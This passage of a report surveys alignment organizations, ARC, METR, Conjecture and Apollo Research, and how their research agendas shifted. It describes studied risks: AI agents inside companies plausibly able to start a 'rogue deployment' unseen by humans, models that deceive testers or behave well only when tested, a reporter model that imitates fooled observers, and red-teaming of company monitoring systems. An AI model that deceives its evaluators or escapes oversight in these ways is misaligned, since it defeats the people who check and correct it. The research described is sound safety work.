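Shlegeris thinks Redwood is at its best when it works out what an AI company should do with imperfect tools and limited time and resources. He now looks for useful, fairly easy work that nobody else may get around to. Interpretability was a bad match for this approach because its greatest potential benefits depended on near-complete success.

Greenblatt is less comfortable with the change. He wonders whether Redwood has overcorrected and now does too little research that would be extremely valuable if it succeeded. He sees the same problem across the field, where a few ambitious projects have occupied people for years and much of the remaining work is unambitious. He would like someone to try neglected projects such as translating the reasoning of future models, which may no longer be in readable words, or building tools that predict how a change in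 training data will alter a model's behavior.

Greenblatt suspects that most of the value of research may come from a few big successes. If so, a group that chooses only manageable projects could complete nearly all of them and still achieve little. But Redwood's first two programs were ambitious, and they used a lot of resources without a rule for when to stop. A short trial with a fixed end date would let its researchers try an ambitious idea again without committing half the organization to it.

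## ARC and METR: a theory group that moved its evaluations team into a separate organization

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) kept its ambitious theoretical research, whereas Redwood gave up its most ambitious research for projects that were more likely to work. For about a year and a half, ARC also ran a team that tested new AI models. In late 2023 that team left to become a separate nonprofit, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR has since grown much larger than ARC, which is still working on a problem that developed from its original one.

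### The diamond and the cameras

ARC's first technical report was *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), by Christiano, Cotra and Xu. They wanted to find a way to train an AI model to tell people what it knows, even when nobody can check the answer.

Their example is a diamond in a vault with so many sensors and moving parts that an AI system has to run it. One part, the predictor, computes what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. Another part searches for actions after which the diamond still appears to be safe. If a thief took the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera, the diamond would still appear to be safe. To predict that image, the predictor probably has to represent the theft somewhere in its internal computations, and this information, which the cameras do not reveal, is its latent knowledge.

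An obvious remedy is to train a second model, the reporter, to determine from the predictor's internal state whether the diamond is there, using correct answers that people supply for cases they understand. But training could produce either an honest reporter, whose answers reflect the information in the predictor's internal state, or an imitator, whose answers match what a person watching the cameras would believe.

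| What happened | What the cameras show | Honest reporter | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | Diamond | "It is there" | "It is there" |
| Ordinary theft | Empty stand | "It is gone" | "It is gone" |
| Theft with a photograph | Diamond | "It is gone" | "It is there" |

The two reporters differ only when the cameras fool people. People cannot label these cases correctly for training because they do not know anything is wrong.

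ARC would have accepted a training method that produced the honest reporter in every plausible scenario anyone could describe. Its researchers tested ideas in a game where a "builder" proposed a method and a "breaker" looked for a way AI might develop that would make the method produce an imitator. One convincing counterexample was enough to reject a proposal.

For example, the builder might give better instruments to the people who label the training cases. The breaker would reply that the reporter can learn to imitate these better-equipped people. One outside proposal was to keep a sensor out of training and use it to catch tampering. But a predictor that models the vault well enough may also predict what the hidden sensor will record, so the check works best if fooling that sensor takes a completely different kind of effort.

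More than three years after the report, no proposal had survived the game, so nobody had a method they could rely on without knowing how the model thinks. The failures don't show that real models would become imitators, because a method that fails in an imagined worst case might still work well in practice. The game let ARC reject an idea in an afternoon of argument, while Redwood needed months of experiments to learn that its filter fell short.

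### Testing whether a model could survive on its own

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 and began working on evaluations at ARC with Christiano. She said in Filan's interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024) that they wanted to know what a responsible AI company should do, and which measurements would show when it needed to take stronger precautions.

The team concentrated on autonomous replication, a model's ability to get money and computing power, copy itself onto other machines and keep running without human help. Barnes chose it because a model that could gather resources and coordinate its copies could do great damage before it was superhuman at any particular task, and its developer could no longer simply switch it off. She did not think most of the risk necessarily came from autonomous replication.

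To build a test, the team described how a disaster might happen and listed what the model would have to do at each stage. It then turned those activities into tasks that a computer could run repeatedly. The tasks lose some realism because evaluators can't ask a model to commit real crimes.

OpenAI invited the team to test GPT-4 before release, as part of a wider program of external red-teaming, and Anthropic gave it early access to Claude. Barnes said the team lacked the access needed to evaluate GPT-4 properly. The team could still draw some conclusions because the model was so limited. It had also forecast how many abilities the public would discover that its tests had missed, and the actual number was at the low end of the forecast.

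From late 2022, Barnes, Christiano and their colleague Hjalmar Wijk also worked on what became known as responsible scaling policies. In such a policy, a company says in advance which test results would make it stop building more powerful models until it had better safeguards. Anthropic was the first to publish one. Barnes thought the idea of organizing these policies around clear stopping points came mostly from ARC, though Anthropic had developed some of its thinking independently.

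### The separation in 2023

The team, then called ARC Evals, announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and in December it took the name METR. According to METR's *Updates*, the team was completing an incubation period. Barnes recalled that the evaluations work had gradually become "a real organization". ARC continued its theory work after the planned separation, which was not a judgment on that work.

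A theory group can work with a handful of mathematicians, but the evaluators needed engineers, contractors to try out the tasks, and confidentiality agreements with AI companies. These different needs probably made a separation sensible even without any disagreement.

The evaluators moved to METR with Barnes, and the theorists stayed at ARC with Christiano. ARC, unlike Ought, therefore kept the people who worked on its founding agenda. In April 2024 Emma Abele, METR's president, became its executive director, and Barnes became head of research. Chris Painter, who ran the policy work, was president by September 2026. ARC had received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. METR raised its own money as an independent charity, and its first large institutional support came in October 2024 from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. The grant is unlikely to have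 caused the separation, which had happened ten months earlier.

### Estimating what a network will do without running it

ARC later shifted its work on latent knowledge from looking directly for a way to train an honest reporter to studying how to explain a model's behavior formally. For example, a camera usually shows a diamond because the diamond is there, but after tampering the same image can come from a photograph. If researchers could explain precisely why the predictor normally forecasts a diamond on camera, they could raise an alarm whenever it did so for another reason.

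A mathematical proof would be the strongest kind of explanation. But as Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes, proofs about large networks are difficult because it is often extremely hard to prove that something has no hidden pattern. The digits of pi look random, for instance, but ARC's researchers noted that mathematicians considered a proof of this out of reach. The researchers therefore assume that no pattern exists until they find one, and then correct their estimate. They call the result a heuristic explanation.

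An invented example shows how such an estimate works. Suppose a network does something dangerous only when ten internal signals are on at once. A researcher has worked out from the network's earlier layers that each signal is on for a tenth of all inputs. If the signals have nothing to do with one another, the probability of danger is

0.1¹⁰ = 1 in 10 billion.

The researcher then examines the connections and finds that five of the signals are copies of a single earlier value, so they always switch on together. They count as one signal, which leaves six:

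0.1⁶ = 1 in a million.

The danger is 10,000 times more likely than it first seemed, and the researcher learned this without seeing the network misbehave. Someone who ran the network on 100,000 random inputs would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Redwood faced a similar limit when testing its injury filter.

Since 2025 ARC has aimed to beat random sampling in this way. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an online survey of alignment research, describes the target as estimates that are certifiably at least as accurate as those from sampling. It puts the number of people working on this at ten or fewer.

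ARC's results so far are mostly about mathematical foundations. In one project, its researchers looked for rules that every good heuristic estimate should obey. They tested a natural rule about accuracy on two well-defined problems, one of which was estimating the average product of several related random quantities. They rejected the rule because it ran into obstacles even with a few simple arguments, and they left the right rule as an open question. Eric Neyman has also published a "computational no-coincidence principle". This is roughly the conjecture that if a program has a property that would be an outrageous coincidence in a random program, then the property has a short explanation that a computer can check. If the conjecture is false, some behavior of neural networks may have no usable explanation.

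One critic of ARC's plan raised a problem that would remain even if the explanations ARC seeks exist. The search for them has to focus on what matters, which is usually judged by whether it helps the model perform well. A secret plan to misbehave later may not help performance now, so the search could miss it. An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the group had much clearer and bolder answers to such questions than a year earlier, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

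### Christiano's departure and return

In April 2024 the US government appointed Christiano head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute. He came back to ARC in 2026 as executive director, while still working one day a week for the institute's successor. He explained his decision in *Returning to ARC* (2026). Jacob Hilton stayed on as vice president of research.

Christiano guessed a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment and control methods will stop working before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he considered ARC the most promising backup plan for that case. The plan assumes that every computation has a good explanation, which he thought very likely. It also assumes that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior, and he gave this less than even odds. Mathematicians have managed to explain the surprising patterns they discovered by hand, and ARC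 hopes that a computer search can do the same for the far more complicated behavior that training produces.

Christiano put ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent. As an illustration, he suggested that its work might lower the risk of an AI takeover from 20 percent to 19.6 percent. Even that small reduction would be an extraordinary achievement for a group of ARC's size, if the figures were anywhere near right. Nobody can check the figures, and he published them while he was recruiting.

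He also conceded a strong argument against his own project. Existing methods may be good enough in principle, but developers may still lose control because they apply them badly. In that case, more people should be improving the methods companies already use.

Christiano saw a significant chance that, if ARC's approach was wrong, its researchers would find out within six to twelve months. This is closer to a failure criterion than anything Ought or Redwood wrote down, although he did not say what result would make ARC stop. AI models already helped with much of ARC's technical work, and ARC was hiring someone to automate more of it, so both progress and failure could come sooner than in earlier theoretical research.

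ARC has hardly changed course in the sense that MIRI did. It gave up one approach to the latent knowledge problem after every proposal had failed in its own game, and turned to other theoretical work that might solve it. The new work was no easier to win support for.

### METR's measures, from survival to the speed of research

METR first tested whether a model could do what it would need to do to survive on its own. These tests could show that a model was still far from dangerous, but they were less useful for measuring how quickly models were getting closer. In the 2024 interview, Barnes said that evaluators most needed a good scale, and suggested that they might use the time a task takes a person.

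METR then built its best-known measure on that idea. A model's "time horizon" is the length of the tasks it completes about half the time, measured by how long skilled people need to do them. METR's *Why donate?* reports that this length doubled about every seven months for six years. That is about ten doublings, so the tasks became more than 1,000 times longer.

With such rapid growth, models come to finish even the longest tasks in the collection, and the evaluators have to make longer ones. Barnes had explained that this is difficult because long tasks are expensive to run, only a few experts can check them, and mistakes in their design take longer to find. An Anthropic engineer who tried one of METR's research tasks at its request spent the whole time on an ambitious idea that didn't work and scored nothing. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI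 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities had become harder to measure.

METR had meanwhile begun to study whole companies as well as individual models. Between March and June 2026 it published a risk report based on access to the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The main conclusion, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR staff also spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a Redwood employee.

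The most ambitious of these projects was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) describes the evidence: results for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, employee surveys, and interviews with about 15 employees.

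The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. But the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included models from other companies. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, which research problems often lack.

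### Drift, or the same question

In three years METR went from testing whether a chatbot could rent a server to measuring the productivity of an AI company. Barnes had connected the two subjects in 2024, which is better evidence of continuity than METR's mission, since the mission is broad enough to cover both. She wanted to know when evaluations stop giving much reassurance, and both replication and automated research are part of the answer. A model that can gather resources and do AI research could search for its own hidden abilities with far more effort than any evaluator, so evaluators could no longer treat last month's test result as an upper limit on what it could do.

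The dates support her account. In May 2024, METR advertised for engineers to build tests of AI research, five months before its first large institutional support and more than two years before the assessment at Anthropic. It gave up older measures because models had become too capable for them, but it has not drifted from its question.

METR's role has changed more. In 2024 Barnes insisted that METR was not checking up on companies for the public. Companies often asked it to run evaluations, and METR treated these requests as practice for its main task of working out how evaluations should be done. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* left open the possibility of a larger role, which would depend partly on companies granting access and on METR hiring enough people without neglecting the science. By 2026 METR was regularly publishing judgments of named companies' safety claims. METR (2025) had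 listed risk assessment as one of three main lines of work the previous November, so this was an announced expansion rather than agenda drift.

Some people inside METR think the science is not ready for formal audits. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the latent knowledge report and now works at METR, argued in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own procedures without learning whether those procedures make anyone safer.

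### Who pays METR, and who lets it in

METR is funded mainly by donations. It states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones, or donations made at their direction. It earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office, and Britain's AI Security Institute is among its supporters. In the six months to August 2026, it raised around $71 million in commitments.

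But the rule makes METR dependent on large gifts, because it has to use donors' money to compete with AI companies' salaries. Barnes wrote in a forum post that METR needs people who understand the latest safety research, and many of them could work at an AI company instead.

Not everyone accepted that METR was independent. After the separation, one forum participant pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded ARC in 2022 while one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives was married to a co-founder of Anthropic, whose models the team was testing. When Barnes left OpenAI, she had signed an agreement not to disparage the company. She told Filan that she had understood it to allow true and reasonable criticism, and that she had sold all her OpenAI shares in 2023.

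Access to companies' models is a more lasting problem for METR than money. METR cannot study an unreleased model unless its developer agrees, and it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it assesses. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators not to depend on the company financially or operationally. METR meets the financial requirement, but it depends on companies operationally because it needs their models to do its work.

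An evaluator in this position may soften its criticism, or choose questions that companies are willing to have answered. METR's record with Anthropic is some evidence against the first worry. In May 2026, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). This was partly because Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff, and METR's earlier research had shown how badly people judge the effect of AI on their own work. Five months later, Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

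The terms of publication have varied. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole text of a lighter review in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reported that it removed nothing and that they did not change their conclusions. In the November assessment, METR had the right to reveal whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the findings depended on the removed material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, so readers could not check the main reasons for METR's conclusions.

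Barnes said in 2024 that nobody should think of METR as providing oversight until outside evaluators were guaranteed access and allowed to disclose what they found. Anthropic has since promised access and allowed more disclosure, but it still decides which evaluators to admit and how much of their evidence the public can see.

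## Conjecture: from a spread of new research bets to a single design, products and advocacy

METR relies on donations, but Conjecture's founders chose venture investment and hoped to earn income from products later. The company started in London in March 2022 with three founders and five employees, who wanted to try many new ideas about alignment at once. Eleven months later it announced a single agenda, and by the end of 2024 its public work was mostly software for programmers.

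### A company for untried ideas

Two of the founders, Connor Leahy and Sid Black, had helped start EleutherAI, an online collective that built large language models and released them for anyone to use. The third, Gabriel Alfour, had run a company of more than 30 people that developed software for the Tezos cryptocurrency. Most of the early staff came from EleutherAI or had been independent researchers.

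When Conjecture introduced itself that April, it named investors including Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub; the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Conjecture raised roughly $10 million in 2022. Leahy held the only board seat and would have three votes if the board grew.

The company had no particular product in mind. Leahy thought it might sell access to useful models, interpretability tools or something else, and he did not expect to need the most advanced AI to make a profit. EleutherAI had released much of its work, but Conjecture would keep its own private by default. Like Soares at MIRI, Leahy worried that alignment research would produce ideas that could make AI more powerful, and he had found such ideas hard to contain in an open community.

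The founders wanted theorists, experimenters and visiting independent researchers to work together on what they called "promising untapped research bets". The LessWrong forum's wiki entry *Conjecture (org)* (2022) lists the history and philosophy of alignment as a third starting direction, alongside work on language models and interpretability.

### Polytopes, simulators and an incubator

Researchers already knew that a single neuron in a network often responds to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars, so its activity alone is ambiguous. The interpretability team therefore looked at combinations of neurons. In many networks, each neuron is either on or off for a given input. While the pattern of on and off stays the same, the network's output follows one linear formula. Each pattern corresponds to a flat-sided region of possible inputs, called a polytope.

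Suppose one neuron responds to cats and cars, and another to fur and bread. If both are on, the input is probably a cat. The team found that polytopes were less ambiguous than neurons. But the number of possible on/off patterns doubles with each added neuron, so 100 neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, far too many to examine one by one.

The second bet was that a language model trained to predict text is best understood as a simulator, as two people argued under the shared pseudonym janus. Such a model can continue a conversation between an honest doctor and a swindler, but neither character's goals are the model's own. On this view, researchers should ask which characters a prompt brings out and what those characters would do, as well as what goals the model itself has. Marks (2024), in *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*,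 later built a mathematical model on the assumption that predictive training produces simulators.

Refine, the third bet, was an incubator for independent researchers. Adam Shimi, who ran it, wanted participants to invent research agendas radically different from existing ones. If it had worked, Conjecture would have helped fill gaps that its own staff had not thought of. The first group had five participants.

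### The retrospective of November 2022

On November 23, 2022, less than two weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Conjecture published *a retrospective after 8 months of work*, in which its staff wrote that "most of our efforts to date have not made meaningful progress" on alignment.

Conjecture judged interpretability research by whether it let people do something they could not do before, and by that standard called the practical value of polytopes "negligible". The simulator idea had been popular, but experienced researchers who already had their own intuitions about language models had not found it helpful, and months of work had produced only one main post. Refine's participants had mostly gained a better understanding of the field, and none of their agendas was radically different, so Conjecture did not plan to run it again. The company had hoped that other organizations would copy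 its secrecy policy, but none had publicly done so.

Conjecture had sought money mainly from the usual alignment funders, which took senior staff away from research for much longer than they expected. By its own account, the company had also put too much effort for several months into making its research easy for funders to understand, and this had held the work back. Its leaders later thought they should have started on products earlier and relied more on venture investors.

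The reasons Conjecture gave differed from one decision to the next:

| Decision | Reason from research or experience | Reason from money |
|---|---|---|
| Follow one agenda instead of many | The early work had achieved little | There was not enough funding for a larger set of bets |
| Stop Refine | It had not produced radically different agendas | None given |
| Run shorter projects and publish rougher results | Staff had learned more in the last two months than in the first six | Polished work had helped fundraising less than they expected |
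| Build a product team | None given | Alignment funders could not pay for ambitious growth |
| Work on coordination between laboratories | Other laboratories were more willing than expected | None given |

Conjecture dropped particular projects because of weak results, but its leaders said they chose a single agenda because funding was limited. They still believed that a larger portfolio gave the best chance of solving alignment. With the same results and secure funding, Conjecture would probably have replaced its failed bets with new ones. Money therefore played a larger part in changing the founding agenda at Conjecture than it did at MIRI or Redwood.

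The collapse of FTX explains only part of the shortage. Bankman-Fried was a backer, and Conjecture had shared its plans with the team at his FTX Future Fund that August. But the company wrote that alignment funding was heavily constrained "even before factoring in recent events", and it had spent the months before the exchange failed pleasing funders. Outside critics later said that Conjecture had mostly failed to raise a large second round from investors sympathetic to effective altruism. The collapse probably made the company's existing need for product income more urgent.

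Conjecture's admission that it shaped its research to please funders deserves some trust, because alignment funders were likely to read it and a company gains little by telling them this. The admission also shifts some of the blame for slow research onto the funders. Conjecture's judgment of its own projects is harder to assess. Its leaders were short of money when they made it, but they named the projects and said what was wrong with each, so other researchers could disagree.

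One participant in a later discussion considered the simulator idea the most important conceptual breakthrough of 2022. Another said that Conjecture's short reports on sparse coding, a way of separating the overlapping concepts inside a network, had led several independent researchers to change direction. About three people had produced that work in two weeks. If the second participant is right, the rushed work that followed Conjecture's change of method was more useful to others than the polytope project it had spent months polishing.

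### Building systems that reason in human steps

Conjecture published its new agenda in *Cognitive Emulation* on February 25, 2023. The company proposed to build systems whose abilities people could predict and limit, and to leave the direct alignment of a superhuman system for later. These systems would copy the steps of human reasoning without simulating the brain's neurons. A chess program built this way, for example, would play well because it reasoned about the game as a good human player does.

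Suppose a business wants software to decide whether to pay an invoice. The business could show the invoice to a large language model and ask for a decision, but nobody would know how the model had made it. A cognitive emulation system would follow the steps of a careful clerk, who would find the order, compare the amounts, check that the goods had arrived and ask a manager about anything that did not match. A language model might read the messy text, while ordinary code compared the amounts. If the system paid a false invoice, an engineer could look for the step that had failed.

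Conjecture used the word "Magic" for any computation that works without anyone understanding how. Its designers would use as little Magic as possible and record where they used it. A test of success was whether an organization could replace a human worker with one of these systems without drastically changing its overall behavior.

Conjecture's argument for safety was that laws and institutions already cope fairly well with beings of roughly human ability. If developers could be sure that a system stayed within that range, those checks would still work. People could then use many such systems to speed up alignment research before anyone released something stronger. It conceded that a careless or malicious user could still cause disaster, and that its route to powerful AI would be slower than the usual one.

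It also credited Ought, MIRI, Christiano and others with similar ideas. Ought's were especially close, because both groups wanted to replace one opaque answer with a chain of steps that people could inspect.

Conjecture shared few technical details because it feared helping developers racing to build more powerful AI. Readers of *Cognitive Emulation* therefore asked for a concrete research path, and one thought the post read more like a wish than an agenda. Another noted that researchers had tried to build AI from understandable parts for decades, and that this approach had worked far worse than deep learning. Conjecture's own post gave the example of Deep Blue, a chess computer that needed a lot of specialized human work and was much weaker than AlphaZero, which learned the game by itself.

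A slower and weaker design can still matter if customers prefer its reliability or if governments forbid the alternatives. One reader asked which of these Conjecture was counting on. The post did not make this clear, but the company later pursued customers who would value reliability, and its founders supported government bans on the alternatives.

Other readers doubted that human-like systems would be safe, because thousands of copies running much faster than people would be unlike any group that existing institutions have had to control. A supporter with a background in neuroscience replied that engineers could inspect and edit such a system, erase its memory and rerun it through thousands of tests, none of which they can do with a person. These abilities would help only if the engineers could recognize a dangerous pattern.

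Readers also disagreed about whether a small company should attempt cognitive emulation. One thought Conjecture had been most useful when it produced ideas that other groups could add to their own work, whereas the new agenda would achieve almost nothing unless the company was extraordinarily successful. Another replied that people neglect such all-or-nothing projects for this reason. The usual argument for neglected research therefore supported having an independent company for the new agenda as much as for the old one.

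### Departures and the first product

The two researchers who did the simulator work left in late 2022. After the company turned to cognitive emulation, many of its interpretability researchers also left, including Lee Sharkey, who had worked on polytopes and led the sparse coding work. He continued with interpretability at Apollo Research, which suggests that at least one of the people closest to the old program still believed in it, although he may also have thought its first results were weak.

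In early 2023 Conjecture released Verbalize, a subscription tool that turns speech into text. The company had promised that product work would not take resources from research, but outside critics estimated that about a third of its staff were working on products by that summer. The critics found Verbalize easy to use but no more powerful than free models such as OpenAI's Whisper, though they knew of no detailed comparison. Building a transcription tool also did little to test whether cognitive emulation was safe.

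Conjecture's next sales pitch was closer to its research. In *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), the company offered businesses systems that would show their reasoning in readable language and let users correct it. It also advised using language models sparingly and keeping a person involved. Customers have ordinary reasons to want these features, so Conjecture could pursue safety and sales with the same design. That makes its choice of agenda weaker evidence that research alone guided the company.

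### The anonymous critique and the replies

In June 2023 the two anonymous critics who had assessed Redwood, one of them a technical alignment researcher, published an even harsher review of Conjecture. They thought that all of Conjecture's public research together fell below the standard of a workshop paper, and that its researchers rarely made clear how confident they were. They also thought that the company, which had grown to at least 22 people, had hired too fast, and they expected its size to make another change of direction harder. They advised most people to work elsewhere.

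The critics also worried about whether Leahy, the chief executive, was trustworthy, partly because of complaints that outsiders could not check, from people the critics would not name. Someone who had known the founders at EleutherAI agreed that only a few of Conjecture's posts were as good as expected, but found the criticism of Leahy's character unconvincing.

They argued that if Conjecture found a successful product, a competitor could copy it and use a better model. To compete, Conjecture would have to either train a leading model itself, which would add to the race it opposed, or rent one from the companies it criticized.

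Conjecture's leaders called the review a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. They agreed that their research output had been weak and pointed out that they had already said so publicly. They accused the critics of relying on confidential fundraising discussions from August 2022 and of paying little attention to the current agenda. The critics replied that over 90 percent of the review came from public information and their own views, and that Conjecture had published too little about cognitive emulation for anyone to evaluate it.

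The most detailed defense came from a commenter who had never worked at the company and had doubts about its new agenda. He argued that a group looking for a rare breakthrough will usually have little to show at first, so people should judge it by how it responds to early failures. He thought Conjecture had responded sensibly by moving faster. The critics answered that funders need some evidence that a breakthrough is likely, and that $10 million and a staff of 20 were a lot to commit on speculation. They considered ARC more promising partly because its theory team had about three people and its founder had made important discoveries before.

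The two sides also disagreed about what Conjecture told its investors. The critics had heard from several sources that Conjecture gave investors the impression that it was mainly a product company, while telling alignment funders something else. The defender had heard from current and former staff that Leahy was direct about wanting to prevent catastrophe. He thought the investors he knew of were unusually sympathetic to that aim and all understood what they were backing.

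Both accounts could be true, because an investor can know that the founders fear extinction and still expect the company to concentrate on sales. Outsiders cannot tell whether they are true without the original presentations. Because the founders controlled the company, the existing investors' motives mattered less than it might seem. But the founders would eventually need more money, and new investors would want to see a product that people paid for.

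### From debates between laboratories to a campaign

When Conjecture began working on coordination in 2022, the work consisted mostly of talking to other researchers. The company hoped public debates would change their minds, and Alfour held one with Christiano. By June 2023 Conjecture's leaders had become more confrontational. In their reply to the critics, they wrote that anyone who cared about ending the race should push for a ban on superintelligence and strongly oppose the companies trying to build it, naming OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Leahy was already meeting British policymakers and giving frequent interviews.

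Much of this advocacy is now done by ControlAI, the campaign group whose work with British lawmakers Alfour has described. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, previously worked on policy at Conjecture. On its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI asks the public to support a prohibition on developing superintelligence. This is close to what MIRI wants, although the people behind ControlAI came from a company that still builds AI software.

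The campaign's proposed ban would remove competitors that cognitive emulation, a slower and more limited design, could not beat. Conjecture therefore has a commercial interest in the policy. That is a weak reason to doubt the founders' sincerity, because they were warning about superintelligence before they had this design to sell.

### Software tools first, emulation last

In December 2024 Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, presented safe AI as a problem of good software engineering. They compared current practice to maintaining a huge program that nobody understands, where engineers change something, run a large set of tests and hope. Their plan had five overlapping phases:

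1. Tactics, a platform that handles databases, logins and connections to AI models, so that a programmer can put a small AI program online with as little as one line of code.
2. CTAC, a programming language with built-in commands for working with AI models.
3. Methods for combining many small programs without losing track of what the whole system can do.
4. Methods for teaching a model one thing at a time and checking what it has learned.
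5. Cognitive emulation.

Conjecture's example for the third phase was Voyager, a research system in which GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing short programs and reusing them. People can see what the system has learned by reading these programs. But Voyager soon filled its library with clumsy, overlapping programs, such as a second version of one for mining exactly five pieces of coal. Conjecture wanted to keep such a library orderly enough for people to supervise as it grew.

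The fourth phase was closest to alignment research. Leahy and Alfour imagined an "empty" language model that developers would first train on patterns of language and reasoning, without facts. Developers could then add facts one by one and watch how each changed the model. But Leahy and Alfour wrote that this was too expensive for Conjecture to pursue, and they invited readers to pay for it. Meanwhile, the company was studying how to predict what a model will learn from a small amount of extra training. The founders called this work highly speculative but reported significant progress.

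Cognitive emulation, the company's main safety proposal in 2023, now came last. The founders said they were starting with tools because poor software infrastructure had slowed their researchers more than a lack of ideas had. They had also already done some work on the last two phases. Still, the phases that Conjecture could sell came first, and it lacked the money for the most ambitious experiment. This looks more like agenda drift than the February 2023 change did, since that was an announced pivot.

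The platform also supported part of the critics' argument about products. Tactics let users switch between model providers, so Conjecture had avoided racing to build the largest models but depended on other companies to supply them. Elicit depends on large developers in the same way.

As of April 2025, Conjecture's latest articles were the roadmap and two tutorials from the same month, one on writing a text-based game and the other on copying a popular web game. By August, Conjecture was offering selected businesses custom systems and access to its tools for their programmers. In June 2026, it still promised a new kind of AI built on cognitive emulation on its home page, *Redefining AI Safety*. It advertised one opening there, an open-ended call for "unusual talent" on the product side. Fast-growing companies usually advertise specific jobs, so Conjecture was probably hiring little by then.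 There was no sign that it had returned to funding many research bets at once.

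## Apollo Research: from interpretability for detecting deception to evaluations and a commercial product

Lee Sharkey, who had led Conjecture's work on sparse coding, co-founded Apollo Research in London in May 2023. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, and the other founders wanted to detect AI models that deceive the people testing them. They planned to study both how models behave and what happens inside them. About two years later, Sharkey and two colleagues took their interpretability research to the company Goodfire. In January 2026 Apollo became a for-profit company and started building a product.

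### Why tests of behavior were not supposed to be enough

Apollo's founders worried most about a model that seems aligned but hides other aims. A model that can recognize a test might behave well only while it is being tested. The founders expected sufficiently capable models to fool every behavioral test, so they thought evaluators would eventually need access to the models' internals. In August 2023, Apollo Research told job applicants that combining behavioral tests with evidence from a model's internals would give stronger assurance than behavioral tests alone.

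The founders also thought interpretability was not yet good enough to use on the best models, so they set up separate teams for interpretability and behavioral tests and planned to combine the results later. The interpretability team would scale up its early experiments and "fail fast", so that Apollo could either invest more or abandon the work. Few alignment organizations have been so open at the start that they might give up part of their agenda, although Apollo set no date and named no result that would count as failure.

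Open Philanthropy gave Apollo a startup grant of about $1.5 million in June 2023 and said Apollo's planned research on evaluating models had "a focus on interpretability" and on detecting deception. When it later gave another $2,178,700 for general support, it described Apollo as an organization that develops evaluations.

At launch, the founders had not chosen a permanent legal form. They would consider a public benefit corporation (PBC) if philanthropic money was scarce and they found a product that could both sell and improve safety, such as audits or interpretability tools. But they were "wary of the potentially misaligned incentives" and would have preferred to rely entirely on philanthropic or public money.

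### Splitting a network into simpler mechanisms

A neural network's parameters are the numbers that developers adjust during training and then leave fixed. Its activations are the temporary values it computes from each input. Most interpretability researchers, including Sharkey in his earlier work, had looked for patterns in activations. In *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, an August 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said he had become dissatisfied with this approach because researchers may find different patterns for a cat in different positions without learning whether the network uses the difference. The parameters contain the procedure that the network follows.

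Apollo's team therefore tried to split up the parameters themselves. The method, which Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, described, treats all of a network's parameters as one long list, θ, and looks for components that add up to it:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

The components have to meet three conditions as closely as possible:

- **Faithfulness:** together they add up to the original parameters.
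- **Minimality:** the network needs only a few of them for any one input.
- **Simplicity:** each contains as little machinery as possible, which the researchers measured roughly by how many independent directions its matrices act on.

Without the simplicity condition, a researcher could present the whole network as a single component and would have explained nothing.

Suppose an invented network has only three parameters, (5, 2, 3), and the method splits them like this:

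(5, 2, 3) = (4, 2, 0) + (1, 0, 3)

The network uses the component (4, 2, 0) to translate French and (1, 0, 3) to do sums. Both rely on the first parameter, so anyone who studied that parameter alone would be confused. If the split is right, deleting the French component will ruin the translations and leave the sums almost unchanged. Researchers hoped to one day isolate the mechanism a model uses to deceive people and watch for inputs that activate it.

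A program finds the components by starting with random ones and improving them step by step. It estimates how much each component affects the output, runs the network again with only the most influential ones, and adjusts those until they reproduce the original output. It also pushes the sum of the components toward the original parameters and penalizes complicated components.

The team tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms it already knew:

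| Toy network | What the method found |
|---|---|
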